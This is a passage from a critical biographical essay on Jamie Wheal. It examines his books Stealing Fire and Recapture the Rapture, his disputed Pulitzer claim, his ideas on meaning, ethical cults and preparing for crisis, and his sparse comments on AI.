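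Kotler doesn't seem to have given his own account of how they divided the work. Wheal's figure of 85 percent refers to the material, not to who did the writing. Kotler was the more experienced author, and his name comes first on the cover. Wheal also told MindBlog that only five of the book's 300 pages discuss "our own work". The two statements can both be true if he meant that he had spent time with the people in the book, but the 85 percent is best taken as a sign of how much he felt the book was his.

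Reviewers disagreed about the evidence. Library Journal called the book "well-documented" but controversial. Bownds followed the notes and found the confusion described earlier. Wheal partly blamed the publisher, saying he had wanted numbered notes in the text but his editor had refused. Leaving out the numbers would make claims harder to trace, but it doesn't explain the broken links. Kirkus Reviews called the book "a jargon-heavy, superficial primer" and described it as a patchwork of case studies from the authors' day jobs. It noted that the book ends with the software billionaire Larry Ellison winning the America's Cup, a yacht race.

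This ending supports Evans's most serious objection. He argued that religious ecstasy has usually changed what people value, whereas Kotler and Wheal recommended it as a way to get more of what successful people already want. He thought the main danger of ecstasy was pride, and that a book about special "Prometheans", many of them rich, could encourage it.

Neither Wheal nor HarperCollins appears to have published sales figures for either book, so outsiders can't compare their sales directly. On Goodreads, a site for readers, 17,588 members wanted to read *Stealing Fire* (2017), but that measures interest rather than purchases. Minter Dialogue, a podcast, called *Stealing Fire* a "global best-seller". A later biography on Integral Life, a website built around Wilber's ideas, uses almost the same phrase for *Stealing Fire* but not for *Recapture the Rapture*. The first book probably sold better,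 since promoters would have had good reason to advertise a second bestseller.

### The Pulitzer claim

The podcast Minter Dialogue also described *Stealing Fire* as "Pulitzer Prize-nominated", a claim Wheal made himself on MindBlog.

Calling *Stealing Fire* a Pulitzer nominee is misleading. The Pulitzer board uses "nominated finalist" for the few works in each category that its juries put forward, usually three, from which the board picks a winner. It calls everything else an entry. A publisher or author can enter a book by filling in a form, sending copies and paying a small fee, and the board discourages entrants from calling themselves nominees. *Stealing Fire* came out in 2017, so it was eligible for the 2018 prizes. *Locking Up Our Own* by James Forman Jr. won for general nonfiction that year, and the other finalists were Suzy Hansen's *Notes on a Foreign Country* and Richard Prum's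 *The Evolution of Beauty*. Most likely, somebody entered *Stealing Fire* and the jury did not choose it.

### The meaning crisis

*Recapture the Rapture* came out on 27 April 2021. In its first part, Wheal argues that people in the West have lost their shared sources of purpose. The phrase "meaning crisis" was already familiar, largely through lectures by the Canadian cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. In Big Think's *Why the world is going crazy*, Wheal described two sources of meaning. "Meaning 1.0" is organized religion, which offered salvation to believers. "Meaning 2.0" is modern liberalism, by which he means democracy, markets, science and the press. It promised progress to everyone. He thinks people have stopped trusting both and are turning to fundamentalism, nihilism and conspiracy theories instead.

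Wheal gave an inaccurate statistic for the decline of religion. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show the week the book came out (*Transcript of Episode 123*), he said that the share of Americans who identify with a religious tradition had fallen from about 70 percent in 2000 to under 50 percent, and credited Pew. Those figures match Gallup's for membership of a church, synagogue or mosque. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, about seven in ten Americans still identified with a religion. By 2025 Pew was reporting that the decline of Christianity in the United States had slowed and might have stopped.

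The link with conspiracy theories is weaker still. If losing their religion led people to believe in them, religious people should be less susceptible. But in 2021 the Public Religion Research Institute found that belief in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, was more common among white evangelical Protestants than among Americans with no religion. Wheal gives stronger examples for distrust in institutions, including Goldman Sachs's conduct before the 2008 financial crisis and McKinsey's advice to the maker of the opioid OxyContin.

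Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive who liked the book, warned Wheal against throwing out modern society along with its faults, since it had lifted most people out of extreme poverty. Rutt thought modern society's real flaw was that it had developed without any sense of limits. Wheal agreed, and said he had come to appreciate the psychologist Steven Pinker's case for progress. Wheal's "Meaning 3.0" is supposed to keep religion's healing, inspiration and fellowship while being open to everybody, as liberalism promised.

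### Rapture ideologies

In some forms of Christianity, the Rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven before a time of catastrophe. Wheal uses "rapture ideology" for any belief, religious or not, that follows the same four steps:

1. The present world is beyond saving.
2. A turning point is coming soon.
3. My group will come through it and be better off.
4. We should therefore get there as fast as possible, whatever happens to everyone else.

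His religious examples are the Islamic State and Christian Zionists who support Israel because they expect it to bring on the final battle. He also told Rutt about technological versions, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope of uploading minds to computers and Elon Musk's plan for colonies in space. He objected that all of them save only a small elite.

The fourth step is the important one. A climate scientist may believe that disaster is close, and a family with a cellar full of supplies may expect to survive it, but neither wants to hurry it along. Space colonies don't clearly fit either. Musk presents them as insurance in case something happens to Earth, which doesn't imply wanting it to happen. The comparison works better as a warning about neglect, because people who expect to leave Earth may put less effort into repairing it.

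Wheal's own writing at times comes close to the pattern of an approaching crisis and a special group. In a summary of *Recapture the Rapture* for the Next Big Idea Club, he tells readers that the world seems "right on time for the End of Time" and that "it's our time to be the rebel misfits" who save it at the last minute. He departs from the pattern by insisting that the rescue must include everyone and that there is no better world to escape to.

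### Hedonic engineering

The second part of *Recapture the Rapture* is a practical guide to hedonic engineering, a method that had already appeared in the late-night lectures at Esalen. The publisher's description for reviewers, NetGalley's *Recapture the Rapture* (2021), promises that the method "mends trauma, heightens inspiration and tightens connections". Wheal chose five kinds of practice based on breathing, movement, music, sexuality and substances. He calls them evolutionary drivers because humans evolved to respond to them strongly, and he likes them because they cost little and need no priest or therapist.

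The idea is most plausible when applied to music. Wheal told The Great Simplification that San communities in the Kalahari hold trance dances more often when relations within the group are tense, a finding he credited to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. People drum and dance together until the quarrels matter less. Wheal calls this "batch forgiveness" because people deal with many small resentments at once instead of talking through each one.

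The other practices range from ordinary to risky. Movement includes massage and other bodywork, and breathing exercises can be gentle or strong enough to alter perception. The sexual practices are meant for couples who treat sex as a deliberate discipline. Rutt compared sex to nitroglycerin because of the jealousy it can cause in communities, and Wheal agreed it was volatile. The chapter on substances covers MDMA at length as a treatment for trauma. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial.

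Wheal tried the program on other people. While writing the book, he told MindBlog that its work on sexuality was a collaboration with the Kinsey Institute, a center for sex research at Indiana University. The topic list for *How To Create Meaning In World Where So Many Are Lost* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Doctor's Farmacy, includes research he conducted with "real life couples". The list doesn't give the number of couples, how long they took part or whether there was a comparison group, and web searches turn up no published trial. Without a comparison group, the research could not show much, because couples who volunteer to spend regular time on their relationship might well feel closer whatever they did with that time.

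According to Rutt, the book argues that nobody could rigorously test these practices one at a time within a lifetime. That may be true of testing every combination, but a researcher could test the whole package much faster by randomly assigning half the couples to it and asking the rest to spend the same time on long walks.

Wheal is also curious about where the insights come from, though he does not claim to know whether the source is inside or outside the brain. He told Evans that the book had reached him over five years, through experiments with these practices and the iPhone messages that came out of them, a process he called "time-travelling sex magic". He suggested to Rutt that large numbers of people should try the practices and compare notes. Rutt, a firm materialist, thought the experiences were unusual patterns of brain activity, and compared similar reports from users of the drug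 DMT to UFO stories, which people pick up from one another. His objection is a good one, because people who had read the same book would not be independent witnesses.

### Ethical cults

According to NetGalley's description, past attempts to combine peak states with deep healing have "almost always ended up with problematic culty communities". Wheal tries to prevent this in the last part of the book, on ethical cult building. He distinguishes "culty cults", which make members submit to a guru, from ethical ones, which "enhance the sovereignty of the individual" and make the group more intelligent. Instead of founding one organization, he wants many small groups to adapt the same free toolkit to their own needs. He also drew up ten ethical guidelines.

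The distinction is sensible but hard to apply from inside a group. Members of a harmful group usually believe it is making them freer, at least at first. Outsiders can more easily check whether members may criticize the leader, see the accounts and leave without losing their friends. Making the techniques freely available doesn't remove the problem. Evans warned in 2017 that when people get rid of priests, new middlemen tend to replace them, "even self-help coaches".

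Most of the available praise for *Recapture the Rapture* comes from people who were friendly with Wheal or were helping to promote the book. Hagens, who introduced him as a friend, said he had marked up only one other book as much. The physician Gabor Maté called it "highly personal, richly informed" in an endorsement for the publisher. Rutt read it quickly and recommended it, but thought readers might also find parts of it annoying. A blogger with no obvious connection to Wheal called it "quite remarkable" in *Book Report* (2022) and found the opening chapters frightening, but doubted that Wheal's solution would work.

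The critics were interested in the same part of the book. *Is An Ethical Cult Possible* accompanied an episode of Conspirituality, a podcast about the overlap between wellness culture and conspiracy theories. The piece described Wheal's program as "sacralized biohacking", and its reading list included investigations of two gurus, Da Free John and Osho. Wheal had rejected the word "biohacking" in his newsletter three months before the book appeared, but it fairly describes a program that adjusts the nervous system to produce religious feelings.

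### How the second book revises the first

Wheal presents *Recapture the Rapture* as a continuation of *Stealing Fire*. He told Hagens that the first book builds a bridge into unfamiliar territory and the second begins to map it. The second book also corrects the first, which treats access as the main problem and spreading the techniques as the solution. By 2021 Wheal had seen people with every technique and plenty of money behave badly, and he no longer thought access was enough. *Recapture the Rapture* therefore adds ethics, service and community, which Evans had found missing from *Stealing Fire* four years earlier.

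The heroes change as well. The publicity for *Stealing Fire* presented Musk as one of the trailblazers who use altered states to outperform the competition, but in 2021 Wheal cited Musk's space colonies as an example of a rapture ideology. The same publicity listed the psychologist Amy Cuddy as a maverick scientist. Cuddy is known for a TED talk on "power posing", the idea that standing in an expansive posture changes a person's hormones and behavior. In 2015, two years before *Stealing Fire* came out, a larger study failed to reproduce the effect on hormones. In his Big Think interview about the second book, Wheal mentioned that many famous studies had failed to replicate and said that "everything you've ever seen on a TED Talk is probably not true."

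## Speaking, podcasts and the turn to civilizational risk and AI

An undated biography of Wheal on the podcast host Podbean lists TED among his speaking venues, together with YPO and two gatherings for entrepreneurs, Summit Series and MaiTai Global. Other biographies also list YPO, without giving a date or the title of a talk. The TED claim holds only in part. FindCenter, a directory of talks and books, lists a talk by Wheal at TEDx Black Rock City, an event at Burning Man. Local organizers run TEDx events under license, so an invitation to one is a smaller distinction than an invitation to TED. Wheal's theme was that getting high had never been easier, but staying high was "just as hard as it's always been." His organization's membership page now lists TEDx rather than TED, and places it among the press outlets that have covered him.

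His interviews are easier to document. The first dated sign that he was turning to a new subject is a 2019 episode of State of Emergence, a podcast about responding to world crises. Its host, Terry Patten, had written a book with Ken Wilber, so Wheal's old integral connections may have helped him get on the show. The episode description still called him an expert on peak performance and did not mention civilizational risk.

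| Date | Program | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Unbeatable Mind | Flow |
| 30 November 2019 | State of Emergence | World crises |
| April 2021 | The Jim Rutt Show | *Recapture the Rapture* |
| 6 April 2022 | The Great Simplification | Preparing for hard times |
| 2022 | The Doctor's Farmacy | Finding meaning |

Wheal has also been a guest on the public radio program To the Best of Our Knowledge, but its page for him gives no date.

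### Homegrown Humans

Wheal uses the phrase "homegrown humans" for regular people doing their best, as opposed to spiritual celebrities, and gave the name to both a podcast and a newsletter. Flow Genome Project's *Homegrown Humans* lists 17 podcast episodes with 16 guests, including Gabor Maté, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the anthropologist Wade Davis and Amy Cuddy, whose episode was subtitled "The Research Behind Bravery". The episodes are undated but probably come from about 2020 and 2021.

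The series ran on Collective Insights, the podcast of Neurohacker Collective, a company that sells supplements meant to sharpen thinking. Hosting it weakens the contrast Wheal was drawing with the wellness business, though it doesn't break his promise to sell no supplements himself.

The newsletter has lasted longer, with older issues on the organization's website going back to 2020. Reletter's *Homegrown Humans Newsletter*, a directory entry from about late April 2026, lists it as a free weekly Substack publication with 163 issues, ranked 105th among free culture newsletters. If Wheal kept to a weekly schedule, the Substack edition began around early 2023. He sometimes reuses material, such as an Easter piece called "Plastic Dashboard Jesus" that appears both among the older issues and in the spring of 2026.

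### The summer of 2017

Wheal dates his disillusion to the summer of 2017, a few months after *Stealing Fire* came out. He told Philosophy for Life that he watched a group of Burning Man regulars run an organization that was supposed to use cryptocurrency to save the world. They had tried all the drugs and workshops he could have recommended, but they failed in a "spectacular and self indulgent fashion", he said, then left for the next party like "a swarm of locusts". He became somewhat depressed that autumn. He could not see what the same methods would do for everybody else if people with all those advantages "can't even get to the starting line with their boots laced up".

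Wheal named neither the organization nor anyone in it, so nobody can check the story. It also has another possible explanation, because new cryptocurrencies were booming that summer and many badly run projects raised money and collapsed without psychedelics being involved. But Wheal concluded that peak experiences are not enough to make people responsible, and a single clear case can establish that. Showing that such experiences make people worse would take much more evidence. Burners Without Borders, a volunteer group that Burning Man participants started while rebuilding homes after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, is an obvious counterexample.

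Wheal blamed the ideal of self-actualization, the pursuit of one's own full potential. He said it lacks the teaching of service to others found in every lasting religion. As a remedy, he proposed offering psychedelic therapy to doctors, nurses, farmers and firefighters, because they had already committed themselves to serving others. This may be a good way to use a scarce treatment, but it implies that the commitment to service has to come from something other than the therapy.

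He had also grown more doubtful about open access. He cited *The Master Switch*, in which the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that communication technologies such as radio begin open and end under central control. Wheal thought psychedelic medicine was going the same way, which would work against the open-source plan in *Stealing Fire*. He still expected an underground to survive.

### Austin's Cassandra

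*Texas Monthly* published Monroe's profile in September 2021, five months after *Recapture the Rapture*. It calls Wheal "Austin's Cassandra of Techno-Optimism," which suggests that his warnings are right but unwelcome, since Cassandra in Greek myth can foresee the future but nobody believes her. In the summary printed with the headline, the magazine describes him "hobnobbing with the likes of Elon Musk" before he turned on the self-optimization scene, and asks whether anyone will listen. His past in that scene makes him a more interesting critic of it, though it might also make a skeptic wonder how much of it he has left behind.

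By then he had been studying the wider crisis for some time. In one issue included in *Homegrown Humans Newsletter*, Flow Genome Project's selection of his best editions, he offers five things to consider when planning the next decade and says the issue condenses about 36 months of research. Its place in the list suggests it dates from January 2022, which would put the start of the research in early 2019, before the pandemic.

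### "A world of hurt"

Wheal gave the fullest account of his expectations to Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification. The episode came out in April 2022, but they probably recorded it around the start of January. Hagens called the film *Don't Look Up* recent and said the stock market was at an all-time high. The market peaked on 3 January and then fell for much of the year.

Wheal's "unfiltered sense" was that "we're in for a world of hurt", because, he reasoned, people do not change until they have to. His main evidence was *Grand Transitions* by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, from which he concluded that growth in fossil fuel use had outpaced growth in renewable energy. He put the net improvement at 1.3 percent at most, without explaining what the figure measured. His broader point about energy was sound, since fossil fuels still supplied more than 80 percent of the world's energy. But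 societies sometimes act early. In 1987, before most people had felt any harm, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although cheap substitutes made that much easier than giving up oil.

Wheal compared the present with Pompeii, which had haunted him as a child because he couldn't understand why people stayed when the volcano had been "blowing for weeks". The volcano had not been erupting for weeks. Pliny the Younger, who saw the eruption from across the bay, described several days of earth tremors beforehand, which alarmed few people because tremors were common there. Most of the inhabitants seem to have escaped. Pompeii is therefore a better example of how hard it is to recognize a warning than of people ignoring an obvious one.

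Wheal then said he thought humanity was unlikely to wake up all at once unless something unpredictable happened, such as the Second Coming or UFOs. Without a general awakening, he suggested, people could think of themselves as building "time capsules of consciousness and culture" for descendants they would never meet. He argued that someone who lives only for personal satisfaction will be crushed when it stops coming, but someone who feels responsible to three generations before and three after can bear more.

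He supported this with studies in which children who knew about three or more generations of their family were less anxious and did better in exams. The best-known research of this kind, by the psychologists Marshall Duke and Robyn Fivush, links knowledge of family stories with higher self-esteem. Duke has warned that the knowledge itself is probably not the cause. Children may benefit instead from talking a lot with their family over dinner, which is also how they hear the stories.

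### Preparing the household and the neighborhood

When asked for practical advice, Wheal began with food, water, power and neighbors. He told listeners to find the 20 percent of preparations that would do most of the good and make them immediately, partly because a campaigner worried about feeding a family can't concentrate on climate policy or anything else. He complained that many progressives refuse to prepare because they don't want to resemble survivalists, and instead stake everything on a "meta systemic global Hail Mary".

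This is sensible advice even for someone who thinks Wheal is far too gloomy. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans and disrupted water supplies. Anyone with stored water and a safe source of heat was better off. Wheal was preparing for another hard freeze when he spoke to Hagens. But the wells and solar panels he mentioned are expensive, and hard to arrange in a rented apartment.

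Wheal didn't think a household could manage alone. No family has all the necessary tools and skills, and everyone will at some point be too exhausted or frightened to cope. He compared a community to the crew on a transatlantic sailing race, who take turns on watch so the others can sleep. Evidence from disasters supports this view. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, relatives and neighbors pulled out most of the people rescued from collapsed buildings.

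Wheal also rejected the idea that small communities could withdraw from the world, because governments, trade and armies would still matter. He cited the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that the Catholic Church destroyed, and the back-to-the-land movement of the 1960s. Hagens asked how a way of life could spread from one community in Texas to perhaps 3,000. Wheal answered with his prediction about a world of hurt, which made this the weakest part of the conversation. He planned to "lead leaders", who would go home and strengthen their own communities. He described the training as a version of Navy SEAL selection "for the apocalypse", with celebration as well as hardship.

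He also said his organization was a tenth of the size it could have been if it had sold only bliss. That claim can't be verified, but Hagens made a similar point about the books, saying that *Recapture the Rapture* had sold fewer copies than *Stealing Fire* and that he thought people did not want to hear its message. Wheal didn't dispute this.

### Expedition behavior

Wheal told Hagens that expedition behavior "trumps everything else", including intelligence and a sense of purpose. He gave the example of a cold, hungry group out after dark on difficult ground. He wanted to know who pitches the shelters and cooks, who notices when a companion is struggling, and how people behave when they disagree. He described someone brilliant who falls apart at the first interruption as "dead weight" on a mountain pass. He made the same case in a newsletter issue from about that time, *Why Your "EB" Counts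 More Than Your IQ or EQ*.

The idea responds directly to the disappointment of 2017. The people he had watched then had had many extraordinary experiences but were bad at ordinary duties, and an expedition exposes that within a day or two. The idea also draws on the work in which he has the most practical experience. Because Wheal sells wilderness training, he has a financial interest in believing this.

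The comparison is limited because members of an expedition usually choose to go, agree on a destination and know one another by name. A city of a million people lacks these conditions, and good conduct won't settle who should pay for its flood barrier. Expedition behavior is most convincing as advice for the small groups Wheal wants to strengthen.

Wheal paired it with what he called radical hope. The phrase comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who wrote about the Crow people after the buffalo had gone and their old idea of a good life no longer made sense. Their chief, Plenty Coups, kept believing that some good future was possible even though he could not picture it. Wheal contrasted this with hoping that a vaccine or a rise in Bitcoin would fix everything. He also cited James Stockdale, an American admiral who survived more than seven years as a prisoner in Vietnam. In Wheal's telling,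 the pessimists in the camps lost the will to live, but the optimists died almost as often, because they counted on being home by Christmas and collapsed when they were not.

### Schmachtenberger and the metacrisis writers

Wheal's closest documented contact among writers on the metacrisis is Daniel Schmachtenberger. Schmachtenberger co-founded Neurohacker Collective and later the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on how societies make sense of large risks. He appeared twice on Wheal's podcast, and one episode was about collective intelligence and existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). Hagens said that someone called Daniel had introduced him to Wheal, very likely Schmachtenberger, who became a regular guest on Hagens's show.

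In his interview with Jules Evans, Wheal credited Schmachtenberger with the argument that the market has captured wisdom. In this argument, the most popular teachers are those best at attracting followers, and a truly wise person may have no talent for that or interest in it. Wheal admitted this applied to people like him. He said that selling supplements distorts a teacher's message and that living on subscriptions tempts a writer to please the audience. His answer was to give away 90 percent of his work and charge a premium for the rest, though he still depends on the free work to attract customers.

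Wheal has other links to the same circle. The British writer Alexander Beiner recommends Wheal's newsletter in his own, The Bigger Picture, alongside those of Evans and Jonathan Rowson, who also writes about the metacrisis. In about mid-2022, Wheal attended a three-day conference in Austin on existential risk, systems theory and human development, and wrote that he had never experienced "a bigger disconnect from the actual stakes". He had been similarly disappointed five years earlier by the people in the cryptocurrency project, who had also gathered to save the world.

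### What he has said about AI

Web searches found no dated, first-hand statement by Wheal about AI from 2023 to 2026. Such a statement would most likely be in his newsletter, whose Substack issues cover most of those years, so the lack of search results does not show that he has ignored the subject. It is not known when he first took it up or what prompted him. In advertising its 2025 Utah course, his organization cited disruption from AI as a reason to train leaders, but did not set out a position.

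Wheal comes closest in his 2021 remarks on rapture ideology, which covered Ray Kurzweil's hope of uploading minds to computers. The Elephant Observatory's *Jamie Wheal Codex*, an AI-assisted summary of his ideas dated April 2026, extends this to the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for the moment when machine intelligence far outstrips our own and transforms human life. The summary is not in Wheal's words, and it doesn't establish what he thinks of today's AI companies or of researchers who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Those researchers would not fit his definition if they want AI development to slow down, because a rapture ideology tries to hasten the turning point.

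Wheal reportedly misjudged how two groups of Donald Trump's supporters would get along. In *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (Burning Shore, 2025), the writer Erik Davis says he had expected Silicon Valley libertarians and conservative Christians to fall out, since the libertarians want to remove limits on technology and the Christians want to defend traditional ones. By March 2025 he thought they were converging instead, and he reported that Wheal had recently admitted "the same predictive error". According to Davis, Wheal connected Silicon Valley's new interest in Christianity with a patriotic turn towards building weapons. Davis had been a guest on Wheal's podcast and is a friendly source, but he is unlikely to have invented Wheal's mistake.

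Wheal may have wrongly expected an alliance because he had argued four years earlier that religious and technological raptures follow the same steps. But if two groups each believe that they alone will be saved, thinking alike can bring them into conflict.

Neither his degrees nor his working life gave Wheal any known training in computer science or AI.

### Staying in his lane

Most published criticism of Wheal concerns his books and courses rather than his commentary on world events. The obvious objection to the commentary is that it covers so many subjects. The selected issues of his newsletter discuss eugenics, critical race theory, transgender swimmers and the legal decisions that he thinks nearly destroyed American democracy. In one issue he made fun of self-appointed Covid experts who became "overnight European military strategists" when Russia invaded Ukraine, and some readers probably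 thought the description applied to him too.

Wheal defends commenting outside his specialty "once or twice a year" in issues such as *Why We Don't Stay In Our Lane*. In another issue, he wrote that taking a fresh look at forbidden topics could show people how to "come together and find higher ground". He added that the arguments demonstrate the methods he teaches in his courses, so the commentary is partly a sample of what he sells. A better defense would be that if the world's dangers share causes, somebody has to look across specialties.

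Some of Wheal's forecasts are specific enough to check. He told Hagens that American higher education, apart from a handful of elite universities, would be "utterly hollowed out" after the pandemic. Many small colleges have closed since, but undergraduate enrollment began growing again in 2023.
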